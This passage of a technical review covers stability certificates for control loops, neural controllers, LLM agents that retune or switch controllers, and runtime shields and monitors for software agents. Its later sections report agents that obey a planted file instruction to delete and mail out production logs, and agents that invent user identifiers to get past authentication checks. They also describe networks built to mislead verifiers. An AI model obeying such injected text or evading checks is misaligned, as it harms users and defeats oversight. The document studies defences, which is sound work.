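where w is the disturbance and v the measurement noise. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and σ the strength of w. Suppose that the actuator delivers m times the command, while the filter assumes that m = 1. Doyle's calculation shows that the loop can be stable only if

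m < 1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Both d and f are greater than 4, so an actuator 6.25 percent too strong destabilises the loop for every choice of q and σ. When both are 1,000, an excess of 0.1 percent is enough. Doyle remarks that such large values were often recommended in control folklore to make designs less sensitive.

The controller is still optimal for its model, just as the certificate for the growth factor of 1.2 is still correct. Doyle concluded that LQG designers must test the margins of each design, as designers using older methods already did. He also suggested giving up some of the filter's optimality by designing it for fictitious noise. In this example, that works if the fictitious noise enters only through the actuator, and the tolerated range of gains approaches that of full-state feedback as the assumed noise gets stronger. If the noise enters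 both states equally, as in the original example, making it stronger never helps, because the 6.25 percent limit holds for every σ.

A network that maximises reward in a single simulator has no guaranteed margin either. The disk margin test and the gain terms in Δ provide a guaranteed margin for each network separately, as Doyle recommended.

### Adaptive controllers and the dynamics left out of the model

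The second warning concerns adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains while they run. By 1980 several groups had proved that such controllers are globally stable. For continuous-time plants, the proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree (the number of poles of its transfer function minus the number of zeros) and an upper limit on the number of poles. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) argued that the designer can't know the relative degree of any physical plant, because every model leaves out some fast dynamics.

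In their main example the designer's model is 2/(s + 1), a plant that responds smoothly to commands with a time constant of one second. The real plant has an additional factor,

229/(s² + 30s + 229)

which slow signals barely reveal. At 1 radian per second it changes the amplitude by less than half a percent and adds a phase lag of 7.5 degrees. At 16.1 radians per second, or about 2.6 cycles per second, it adds 94 degrees, which brings the plant's total lag to 180 degrees. Feedback that should oppose an oscillation at this frequency reinforces it instead. With a constant feedback gain, the model is stable however large the gain is, but the real plant becomes unstable when the gain exceeds about 17.

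The adaptive controller starts with a feedback gain of 0.65, far below this limit. However, it changes its gains in proportion to the product of the tracking error and a measured signal. If both contain an oscillation at the same frequency, the product generally has a nonzero average, so the gains keep drifting in one direction for as long as the oscillation lasts. Rohrs and colleagues simulated several cases:

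| Reference signal | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | slow drift, then unstable |

In the last two cases, the output seems settled for a long time while the gain drifts towards the point of instability, so the controller would pass a short test. A smaller disturbance only delays the failure, and halving its size makes the failure take four times as long to appear.

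After the paper, the journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, who had helped develop self-tuning regulators. Åström accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A constant reference signal can determine only one parameter, and this controller adjusts two, so disturbances can push the pair along a line of equally good values. A sinusoidal reference with a low enough frequency and a large enough amplitude determines both parameters and prevents the drift. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". If the reference is not informative enough, the controller can add small test signals or stop adapting.

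Rohrs and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They agreed that informative signals help, but noted that the inputs that destabilised their controller also count as informative by the usual measure. The useful signals must be at low frequencies and strong enough to outweigh the harmful ones. Even then, the loop may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

A more complete answer took decades. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) established robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states are all measurable, using a projection algorithm that keeps the adapted gains within fixed limits. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) then proved that, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the Rohrs example, projection keeps every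 signal bounded for any reference signal. The paper describes most earlier replies as qualitative or local. Boundedness is a weaker guarantee than convergence, but it rules out the runaway behaviour in the table.

The certificates for neural controllers avoid gain drift because they assume fixed weights. If a network keeps learning after deployment, its certificate no longer applies after the first update unless the training method preserves it.

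### Intervals instead of exact matrices

Three recent lines of work try to assume less about the plant. *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) allows each entry of A and B to lie anywhere in a known interval. The usual stability condition multiplies A by itself, so the paper rewrites it as a larger matrix condition in which A and B appear only linearly. If this condition holds at every corner of the set, where each entry is at one end of its interval, it holds for every combination in between.

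For the one-neuron loop with a growth factor between 1.1 and 1.3, only the two end values need checking. V = x² passes at both for any region smaller than |x| < 2.64, which is the true limit for a factor of 1.3. This certificate would have been correct for the plant in the wrong-model example.

With n states and m inputs there can be 2^(n(n+m)) corners. If every entry is uncertain, the pendulum has 64 and the four-state car has 1,048,576. Zhang and Xu also give three tests that need less computation because they don't enumerate the corners. They prove that the three tests always succeed or fail together, so the choice among them affects only how much computation is needed. All three can miss certificates that the full corner test would find.

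The network must also output zero when the state is zero. Otherwise, uncertainty in A would move the equilibrium, but a single V can be zero at only one equilibrium. For example, if the one-neuron controller had an extra constant output of 0.1, the loop would settle at 0.17 with a growth factor of 1.2 and at 0.20 with a factor of 1.3.

### Certificates from recorded data

An interval still has to come from somewhere. In June 2026, Zhang, Coulson and Xu, in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, replaced the plant's matrices with recordings of its states and inputs. Suppose that the recording has n + m steps. Put the states before each step into the columns of a matrix X₋, the inputs into U₋ and the states after each step into X₊. For a linear plant without noise,

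X₊ = AX₋ + BU₋

If the columns of X₋ and U₋ together are linearly independent, this equation determines A and B. Substituting the data into the LMI then gives a test that is equivalent to the model-based one and the same size. The user doesn't need to write down a model, but the proof still assumes that the plant is linear and that the network receives the whole state.

With noise, many pairs (A, B) are consistent with the recording. The user supplies a bound on the total noise, and a larger LMI certifies the loop for every consistent pair. The user no longer has to estimate a model and then its error, but the certificate still requires the noise bound to be true.

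If the assumed noise bound is too small, a certificate may not cover the true plant. Suppose the plant x⁺ = 1.3x + u runs with the one-neuron controller for two steps from x = 1. The states are 1, 0.691 and 0.419, and solving the two resulting equations recovers the coefficients 1.3 and 1. If the last reading is 0.01 too high, the estimates become 1.195 and 0.827. With these estimates, the loop appears stable for starting states up to 3.39, although the true limit is 2.64. A noise bound of 0.001 would exclude the true plant from the certified set, so the proof would not apply to it.

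The fit is so sensitive because the controller chose the inputs. Its commands were −0.61 and −0.69 times the state, so the recording has little information to separate the effect of the state from that of the input. With a linear controller, the ratio would be constant and no amount of noiseless data could separate them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop recordings may not be rich enough and suggest designed experiments on the plant without the controller, which may be difficult if the plant needs control to stay upright.

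The paper tests the method in simulation on a linearised pendulum with the network of Yin and colleagues, using only three time steps of data. The certified region had an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it, about 20 percent less. The noise was very small, with no single error above about 0.0007 radians or radians per second. The paper describes the pendulum as the one from Yin and colleagues but gives a friction coefficient of 0.05, where the original gives 0.5. One of these figures may be a misprint, but a certificate computed with one does not automatically apply to a pendulum with the other.

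Other methods drop the linear model. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) computes a controller for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet and proves convergence close to the desired height. To get a wider estimate of the region of attraction, the paper determines numerically where V decreases. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) trains a network to learn V from data. Its guarantee depends on a condition of input-to-state stability, which means roughly that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations.

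When the Lyapunov function V is a ReLU network trained on samples, *Hyperlyve* (2026) also checks it between the samples. The method divides the state space into the regions on which the network is linear and verifies the Lyapunov conditions throughout each one, using the plant's nonlinear equations directly. This avoids the error from linearising the plant, but the equations still have to be correct.

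### Doing without a known equilibrium

Incremental analysis still works when a network's biases remove the equilibrium altogether, but the runs then approach one another without settling anywhere. The counterexample in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, mentioned in the performance section, is the loop

x(k+1) = (0.5 + β(k)) x(k) + b

where b is the constant output of a trivial network and β(k) is 0.2 at even steps and 0.1 at odd steps. Every two steps multiply the distance between any two runs by 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so all runs approach one another. The LMI agrees, with a solution at P = 0.245. But if b = 1, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. A resting point x* would have to satisfy both x* = 0.7x* + 1 and x* = 0.6x* + 1, which is impossible.

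The paper also proves that every undisturbed run stays bounded if the uncertainty satisfies a slightly stronger constraint that weights recent steps more than old ones. An engineer can now prove convergence to a point without knowing where the equilibrium is, but has to show that some run converges to an equilibrium.

The incremental test also keeps the assumption that the loop is well-posed, meaning that each pair of initial state and disturbance produces exactly one trajectory. Without this assumption, the distance between two runs is not well defined.

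### From the proof to the device

Even when the plant satisfies every assumption, the computer that finds the certificate and the computer that runs the controller both use rounded numbers.

Solver error is the easier problem. Yin and colleagues require a small margin to guard against it. A stricter safeguard is to round P and the multipliers to short decimals and repeat the test in exact fractions. In the one-neuron example, the test matrix has diagonal entries −0.04 and −0.96 and determinant 0.032, so it is negative definite, and this calculation involves no rounding. The certificate also requires that tanh(3.32) be at least 0.996, which can be proved with a bound on the exponential function. The same method works for larger matrices if the plant and network weights are stored as exact decimals or binary numbers.

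Rounding inside the deployed network is harder to cover. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, so a network's output can depend on the order in which a chip adds terms. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish correctly bounding a network's ideal, full-precision output from bounding its output on the actual device. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

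Those networks were built to deceive, so the result matters most when a certificate must cover a network from an untrusted supplier. In an ordinary controller with moderate weights, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with sensor noise. They can then be treated in the proof as one more bounded disturbance, if someone has computed a valid bound for the chip that runs the controller.

Quantised networks, which store weights and signals with only a few bits to save memory and power, need more care. Suppose the one-neuron controller rounds its command to the nearest multiple of 0.01. When |x| is below about 0.006, the command is zero and the state grows by 20 percent per step. The equilibrium is therefore unstable, even though the certificate for the unrounded controller is correct. The loop still works well in practice, because the rounding error is at most 0.005 and every run from the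 certified interval ends up within about 0.0083 of zero. A certificate for the rounded controller can therefore guarantee convergence only to a small band around the equilibrium.

Rounding each neuron's output also invalidates the inequalities used for tanh. A rounded tanh outputs 0 for inputs below half a rounding step, then jumps to a full step. Its local sector is [0, 2] instead of an interval just below 1, and its slope has no upper limit, so the off-by-one IQC and the usual Lipschitz bounds don't apply. Rounded weights are simpler, since the engineer can run the whole test again with them.

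Hardware tests can show how well a controller works, but they test a certificate only if they also check its assumptions. For example, Pries and Ryll's drone flights in strong wind are good evidence for the controller, but they do not test the exact model that its basic stability proof assumes.

A more direct test is to record the states during a run and compare each one with the model's prediction. In the wrong-model example, the first step from x = 3 raises V from 9 to 9.63, which the certificate rules out, so one step is enough to detect the error. From x = 1, V falls as it should, but the state moves to 0.69 instead of the predicted 0.59. That difference shows that the growth factor is wrong before the state comes near the part of the region where the loop diverges.

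## What has been proved about physical control loops that contain an AI agent?

The certificates described so far cover a controller that stays the same while the machine runs. An engineer might instead let an AI agent change the controller's gains, replace the controller with another, or design a new one. An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own steps and tools while it runs. Lyapunov functions still apply, because the plant is still a physical machine with a measurable state, but the closed loop now includes everything the agent does to the controller.

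### Five levels of authority

A control-theoretic framework from March 2026 ranks AI agents in control loops by what they are allowed to change at run time, not by how capable they are. The examples below are for a car.

| Level | What the agent may change | Example | Resulting closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, because the control law is fixed | A trained steering network | The kind studied so far |
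| 2 | The controller's parameters | Gentler steering on ice | Varies with time |
| 3 | Which controller is in use | From lane keeping to parking | Switches between known laws |
| 4 | How the parts of the control system fit together | A new position estimator feeds the controller | Switches, and its internal memory can jump |
| 5 | The goal, or the design of the controller itself | Stopping at the roadside, with a new controller for it | Follows laws that nobody listed in advance |

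Most published systems work at a single level. At level 2, *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes a language model that retunes a PID controller, the standard industrial type, whose three gains weight the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The model repeatedly receives the current gains and some performance figures, then proposes new gains. The survey describes this loop as improving performance "while maintaining stability", but repeated tuning does not by itself keep the gains in a stabilising range. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes agents that identify the plant, design controllers and retune them for machines that process material from one roll to another. Every change these agents propose must pass a simulation before it reaches the equipment, although the equipment may behave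 differently from the simulation.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) obtain a certificate by using agents only at design time. Language-model agents turn plain-language requirements into a control problem, and a solver for linear matrix inequalities computes a controller with a certified gain bound. The certificate covers the finished controller, but not an agent that keeps replacing one certified controller with another while the machine runs.

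### Why switching needs a speed limit

For the plant x₁⁺ = u₁, x₂⁺ = u₂ from the training section, the controllers u = (3x₂, 0) and u = (0, 3x₁) each bring the state to zero in two steps. But an agent that alternates between them at every step takes the state from (0, 1) to (3, 0), then to (0, 9) and (27, 0). If it keeps each controller for at least two steps, the state goes to zero.

The framework's first theorem gives a general limit. It extends the average dwell-time condition that Hespanha and Morse published in 1999 to an agent that also adjusts parameters. Give each controller p its own Lyapunov function V_p(x, θ), where θ holds the adjustable parameters. The theorem makes four assumptions:

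- V_p always lies between two fixed positive multiples of ‖x‖².
- While θ is held still, V_p falls at a relative rate of at least γ per second.
- θ stays in a bounded set and moves at a speed of at most ρ, which adds at most LρV_p to the rate of change of V_p.
- At any given state, one controller's function is at most ν times another's.

Between switches, these assumptions give

dV/dt ≤ −γV + LρV = −(γ − Lρ)V

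so τ seconds without a switch multiply V by at most e^(−(γ−Lρ)τ). The next switch changes which function we are tracking, and this can multiply V by up to ν. The fall outweighs the jump if

τ > ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

The limit has to hold only on average, so the agent may make a fixed number of extra switches in a burst, each of which can raise V by a factor of ν. Under this limit, the plant's state converges exponentially to zero, while the parameters only stay bounded.

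With the constants from the framework's own simulation (γ = 0.609, ν = 2.2, L = 0.8), an agent that does not adapt must wait about 1.3 seconds between switches. The required wait grows with the speed at which the agent adjusts parameters, reaching 2.1 seconds at a speed of 0.3 per second. Above 0.76 per second, no wait is long enough, because adaptation can raise V as fast as the controller lowers it. If one agent retunes and another switches, neither can certify its own part alone, because the limit depends on both.

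The theorem holds for any switching pattern within the limit, whatever the agent's reasons for switching. The pattern can be random or based on old information. But the theorem requires every controller on the agent's list to be stabilising for every permitted value of θ.

The limit can be far too strict if the Lyapunov functions are poorly chosen. For the two controllers above, V₁ = 0.1x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 0.1x₂² each fall by at least 10 percent per step under their own controller, but a switch can multiply V by 10, so the discrete-time version of the rule requires 22 steps between switches. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 makes each function fall by at least 91 percent per step. A switch can then multiply V by 100, but the rule requires only two steps between switches, which is the actual minimum for this loop.

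If a single function works for every controller, ν is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the agent can switch arbitrarily often. The pendulum certificate in the first section used one function for every permitted strength of gravity. No such function exists for the two controllers here, because alternating between them can make the system diverge.

Certificates for neural controllers usually hold only inside an ellipsoid V_p ≤ 1, and a state inside one controller's ellipsoid may be outside another's. With a strict minimum of τ seconds between switches, V_p falls from at most 1 to below 1/ν before the next switch, so the next controller's function starts below 1 and the state is already in the new ellipsoid. A limit on the average wait is not enough, because a burst of quick switches could carry the state out of the ellipsoid.

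### Enforcing the limit

The framework's simulation switches between two stable linear loops and varies the waiting time. The predicted minimum waiting time without delay is 1.30 seconds. According to the text, the simulated loop became unstable below about 1.2 seconds, but the figure caption gives about 1.35. A boundary at 1.2 would fit a slightly cautious test, but a boundary at 1.35 would mean that some waiting times that are safe according to the theorem are unstable, so at least one of the constants would have to be wrong. The constants are estimated from the loops' eigenvalues, with γ taken directly from the slowest one. A quadratic function of the state can fall up to twice as fast as the state itself, so the close match between prediction and simulation may be partly luck.

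An agent that always picks the controller that currently looks best can easily break the limit. Hysteresis prevents this. Let the score η measure how much better controller 1 looks than controller 2. The agent switches to controller 1 only when η rises to h, and back to controller 2 only when η falls to −h. Between two switches the score must change by at least 2h, so if it never changes faster than M per second, the switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. For the 2.1-second wait above and M = 1, h must be slightly more than 1.05.

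The bound M exists when the score is a smooth function of a state that stays in a bounded region. A language model's preference has no such bound, because it can reverse from one call to the next after a small change in the prompt. A timer in ordinary code is safer for such an agent, because it blocks every switch until the required time has passed, whatever the model outputs. However, the timer also prevents the agent from leaving a controller early, which is harmful if a fault has made that controller unsuitable.

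### The stability budget

The second theorem tries to cover adaptation, delay and switching together. In the simplified form used for the simulation, it computes

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ̄ − ln ν/τ

where τ̄ is the total delay, β is the loop's sensitivity to delay, and τ is now the average time between switches. The rate γ is a budget that the other three terms spend, and the loop is supposed to be stable if something is left over. The full version has further terms for changes to the controller's design and counts changes of controller and changes of architecture separately. With β = 2.5 and the earlier constants, the agent must wait this long between switches:

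| Adaptation speed ρ | Wait with no delay | Wait with 0.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 s | 2.2 s |
| 0.15 | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.3 | 2.1 s | 6.6 s |
| 0.6 | 6.1 s | no wait is enough |

As stated, two of the theorem's assumptions can both hold only if the agent's frozen parameters are all zero, which leaves the agent nothing to adapt. The theorem concludes that the whole augmented state, which includes the agent's parameters as well as the plant's state, shrinks exponentially to zero. It assumes that V is at least a fixed positive multiple α of the squared size of that state, and that V falls at the rate γ while the parameters are frozen. If a parameter is frozen at 0.2, the first assumption keeps V at or above 0.04α forever, but the second makes V fall to zero.

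The repair is to copy the first theorem by bounding V above and below by the size of the plant's state alone, or of the plant's state together with any memory that does return to rest, and separately assuming that the parameters stay in a bounded set. The same calculation then works and the budget formula still holds, but the conclusion is weaker because the machine returns to its equilibrium while the parameters and design variables need not settle. Another version of the same work proves only the results for adaptation with switching and delay with switching. It describes the fully coupled case as open, which is accurate for the theorem as printed.

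The simulation does not settle the matter, since it tests only two cases, both far from the boundary. In one, ρ = 0.15, the delay is 0.03 seconds and switches are 4 seconds apart, so λ = 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the loop converges. In the other, ρ = 3.5, the delay is 0.2 seconds and switches are 0.4 seconds apart, so λ = −4.66, and the loop diverges. A positive λ guarantees stability once the theorem is repaired and the constants are right, but a negative λ does not prove instability, although the framework presents the sign of λ as a reliable early warning of it. Similarly, the two-step switching above was stable even though the first pair of Lyapunov functions required 22 steps.

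The budget also adds up every delay in the system, from sensors to reasoning and tool calls. With these constants, a total delay of 0.24 seconds uses up all of γ, and a call to a large language model often takes longer. If the motor has to wait for the model's answer, the model's latency belongs in that total. But if a conventional controller keeps running on its old settings while the model runs, measurements still reach the motor on time. The model's latency then delays only its decisions, which does not affect stability under the first theorem. It seems to me a mistake to count both kinds of delay in the same total.

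The analysis sets the ambiguity of language to zero, so it doesn't cover an agent misreading an instruction. According to the analysis, the constants are also hard to estimate when a language model makes the changes. L and ν can be computed from the list of permitted controllers and parameters, but ρ depends on the agent, and nobody can tell from a language model's weights how fast it will change a gain. An engineer can impose ρ with a rate limiter, just as a timer imposes τ.

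### A language model above a certified loop

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems that combine language models with physical control and finds the same layered design in most fields. The model runs every few seconds or minutes. It reads measurements, logs and instructions, then sends a conventional controller a target, a limit, a set of gains or a choice of mode. The controller runs at full speed with these settings and keeps the previous ones if a call to the model fails.

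The guarantees that remain depend on how the model is used. If it only helps at design time, engineers can verify the finished controller with the usual tools, and the guarantee is as strong as for any other design. If it supervises a running controller, the guarantee comes from the inner loop and from filters that check the model's settings. If it issues motor commands itself, as the robot model RT-2 does, it has essentially no formal guarantee of its own, and safety depends on an external filter that can veto or correct each command.

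Du and Chan describe inner-loop stability as preserved in the supervisory case, but this is true only for settings that the inner loop's certificate covers. In the one-neuron loop, for example, the certificate for actuator errors allows the delivered command to be anywhere from 90 to 110 percent of −0.8 tanh(x), with a different percentage at every step. An agent that retunes the gain between 0.72 and 0.88 produces the same set of loops. If the actuator itself is exact, the certificate therefore also covers the agent for |x| ≤ 3.32, however fast it retunes and whatever its reasons. The certificate does not cover a gain of 0.6.

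Targets need care too, even though a new target leaves the gains alone. Suppose the agent chooses the target r, and the controller is

u = −0.8 tanh(x − r) − 0.2r

The distance from the target, e = x − r, then follows the familiar loop e⁺ = 1.2e − 0.8 tanh(e), which has a certificate for |e| ≤ 3.32. If the plant is at rest at 0 and the agent moves the target to 5, e becomes −5, which is outside the true region of attraction. The command is −0.2, so the state moves away from the target and the loop diverges, even though the controller is certified and the target is a valid equilibrium.

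A filter can prevent this by accepting a new target only if the current state is within 3.32 of it. The agent can first request a target of 3.3, and after seven steps the state reaches 1.71, which is close enough for the filter to accept a target of 5. The March framework proves more generally that if the machine cannot leave a safe set between decisions, and a supervisor rejects every decision that would take it out, the machine stays in the set permanently. This result doesn't depend on the agent's competence, but it requires a correct model of the plant and a safe set that the machine stays in under every accepted setting.

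Du and Chan also outline a way to tolerate bad settings without rejecting them, by treating the model's error as a disturbance. If the controller's command changes by at most a fixed multiple of the error in its settings, and the inner loop turns bounded disturbances into bounded deviations, then the machine should stay near its goal as long as the errors are bounded. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and they regard the missing bound on the model's error as the main open problem, since a language model can be confident and wrong.

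Even a good statistical bound on the model's errors would allow an occasional dangerous one. A model that is called every minute and sends a dangerously wrong setting once in 10,000 calls does so about once a week on average. If the certificate covers only a limited region, as it does for every unstable plant whose actuator has a limit, a single large error can push the state out of that region permanently. Ordinary code can bound the error with certainty by clipping each number to its certified range. Clipping does not work for a choice of mode, because a mode cannot be nearly correct. Mode changes have to rely instead on the timer and the check on the new controller's region, but Du and Chan found that the literature has largely not analyzed stability when language models trigger these changes.

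Some recent industrial designs build checks around the model. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) objects to deploying language models directly in safety-critical plants because they are non-deterministic, can hallucinate and have no built-in understanding of physics. Schall proposes a multi-agent architecture with validation based on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) assign one language-model operator to each feedback loop of a dairy barn's ventilation system. They tested this design over a four-day scenario with a small model that ran offline and made a decision every five minutes.

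When the barn's operators make conflicting requests, an orchestrator resolves them by fixed priorities, using selectors that pick the smallest or largest request. If one loop's output is 40 percent fan speed to keep the barn warm and another's is 60 percent to clear the air, a maximum selector chooses 60. Nogueira and Skogestad state that every such conflict has a deterministic resolution regardless of what the language models output. This claim is easiest to accept for the variant whose orchestrator is a chain of rules. They also tested a variant with a language model as orchestrator, where the claim depends on the selectors staying in ordinary code. In both variants, the guarantee concerns which constraint takes priority. It does not establish that the fans and the barn's temperature form a stable loop, or that the temperature the operator requests is good for the cows.

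## Which guarantees carry over to AI agents that act in software?

When an agent writes code, browses the web or negotiates a price, its plant is a file system, a set of websites or another person rather than a physical machine, and its commands are tool calls such as "delete this file". Ideas from control theory still work in this setting if they need only a set of states and a rule for moving between them, but those that need quantities to vary smoothly mostly do not.

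### Stating the environment and the region of validity

A control certificate names the modelling errors it allows for and the starting states from which it holds. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) keeps this form almost unchanged for software. A filter, called a shield, sits between the agent and its tools. An engineer picks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and the answers make up the state. For each state, the shield lists the types of tool call it allows. It always allows HALT, which hands control to a human.

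The model of the plant is a table of probabilities, with one row for each state and type of call, showing how likely each next state is. Logs of earlier runs supply the estimates. The uncertainty set contains every table whose rows differ from the logged frequencies by at most β, where the difference is the sum of the absolute changes in the row and

β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

Here n is the number of logged uses of the call in that state, k the number of possible next states, R the number of rows, and δ the accepted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the sets estimated from the logs. The program then works backwards from the last step, assuming at each step the worst permitted call and the worst probabilities in the set. If the resulting risk at the start is at most ε, then with confidence 1 − δ every agent behind the shield has at most probability ε of reaching an unsafe state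 within the allowed number of steps. The guarantee does not depend on the language model, so an operator can replace the model without computing a new certificate.

Even a long record of harmless use may support only a weak guarantee. Suppose a call has worked all 4,000 times in the logs but could in principle do irreversible harm. With k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064, and the proof must allow for harm in half that share of calls, or 3.2 percent. An agent that makes the call ten times then has a certified risk of 28 percent. Lowering this to 5 percent would take about 158,000 harmless uses. The shield therefore tends to block such calls, and it treats a call that never appears in the logs as completely unknown.

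Baheri and Wei tested shields in a simulated file system, using logs from a careful agent that never came near the dangerous sequences. One shield treated the logged frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield stopped the adversary by blocking about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call. A cruder rule, which blocked every combination seen fewer than ten times, was also safe but blocked about 77.

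They then put seven agents behind one shield, a scripted one and six based on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In some runs, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The agents' rates of unsafe runs ranged from zero to 84.7 percent without the shield, and none of the 1,050 runs with it was unsafe. Without the shield, one 7-billion-parameter agent obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked runs. The shield blocked its deletions, and its success rate at the real task stayed at 55.3 percent. A 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent because, after a blocked call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

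These models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the theorem holds for agents of any ability if the engineer describes the environment correctly. The chosen facts must capture everything in the past that affects what happens next, and the engineer must list every possible result of each call. A more capable agent is more likely to find an effect that the list omits. A statistical test on the logs can expose a missing fact but cannot show that none is missing. When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact that records confirmation, such a test flagged 4 of the 7 rows it could check.

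### Invariance enforced outside the model

Invariance carries over to software agents better than any other idea from control theory. A set of states is invariant if the system can't leave it. A supervisor can keep a physical machine in such a set by vetoing decisions, and an ordinary program can do the same for a software agent by rejecting every tool call that would break a rule. A program can also enforce rate limits this way, including the minimum wait between controller switches.

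The layer that checks agents' actions can be very small, but it has to be correct. For example, a program might enforce a $500 spending limit by approving a payment only if the total stays within the limit. If $450 is already spent and two agents each request $40, both checks can pass before the program records either payment, and the total reaches $530. To prevent this, the program must check and record each payment in one indivisible operation.

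*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules about whole sequences of calls. One rule requires an airline agent to check, before every cancellation, that no flight on the same reservation has already flown. The agent writes its plan as a graph of steps and conditions, and Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every path through the graph obeys the rules. While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the history and blocks violations. If a call is blocked, the agent can consult the plan for another route.

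The tests covered 207 tasks and four language models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed without breaking a rule, next to the best result from unguarded agents and three earlier guardrails.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4-mini: best alternative | Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6: best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 50.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail orders | 20.2 | 35.1 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
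| Files and documents | 2.3 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, which is less surprising given that the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that define a violation. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement works and leaves agents useful, but not that the formulas capture everything the airline meant. Enforcement also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from $0.32 without guardrails to about $0.80.

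The monitor provides the hard guarantee. On the airline tasks, with verified plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke rules in 20 percent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 42 percent. The plan is still useful for rules that require an action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor can stop a forbidden action but cannot make an agent carry out a required one. Dafny can check that every path in the plan to a successful finish includes the required step.

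Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes agents less useful. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a loss of usefulness it calls a "verifier tax" and attributes it to models that invent user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or look for another unsafe route after a block. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking a forbidden action improved both safety and task success on a benchmark where that action could silently corrupt a record and make the task impossible to finish. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies its rules while the model is still generating the call, and reports full conformance with utility equal to or better than that of existing guardrails. These results are consistent if enforcement does little to reduce usefulness when a permitted route to the goal exists and the agent can find it.

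A monitor can check only the actions that pass through it. If an agent is allowed to run a Python script, a check on the tool call may miss a network connection that the script opens. *Tether* (2026) therefore applies its rules to the observed side effects of each action, not just to the tool call. The rules are written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, so an engineer can prove that they imply a broader property, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) reduces the problem earlier by treating every tool the agent can see as temporary authority and hiding high-risk tools it does not need. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules that draw finer distinctions depend on recorded content, some of which an attacker may be able to write.

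Someone also has to write the rules. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a hazard analysis of the agent's workflow and turns the resulting safety requirements into limits on data flows and tool sequences. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl and Maisel, 2026) uses a language model to translate written policies into Cedar, a formal policy language. On a medical benchmark, the translation covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded rules. A verifier can then check the formal policy, but people still have to judge whether it matches the meaning of the original document.

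### When refusing is not safe

Baheri and Wei assume that stopping is always safe. That is reasonable for an unsent email, but not for a half-finished database migration or a moving car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrow a control-theoretic safety filter that looks ahead and takes over while recovery is still possible. Its central quantity is

V(z) = max over policies of (min over time of the distance to failure)

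where z is the situation as the agent represents it. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable whatever the agent does next.

One test uses a shopping agent that can remove only a few items from a cart before checkout and must end within a $50 budget. Suppose the cart holds items costing $40, $30, $25 and $10, and two removals remain. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $35, which is $15 under budget, so V is 15. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the total falls from $105 to $95, but the lowest total it can then reach is $55, which is over budget. A guardrail that checked only the total would approve this removal because it lowers the total.

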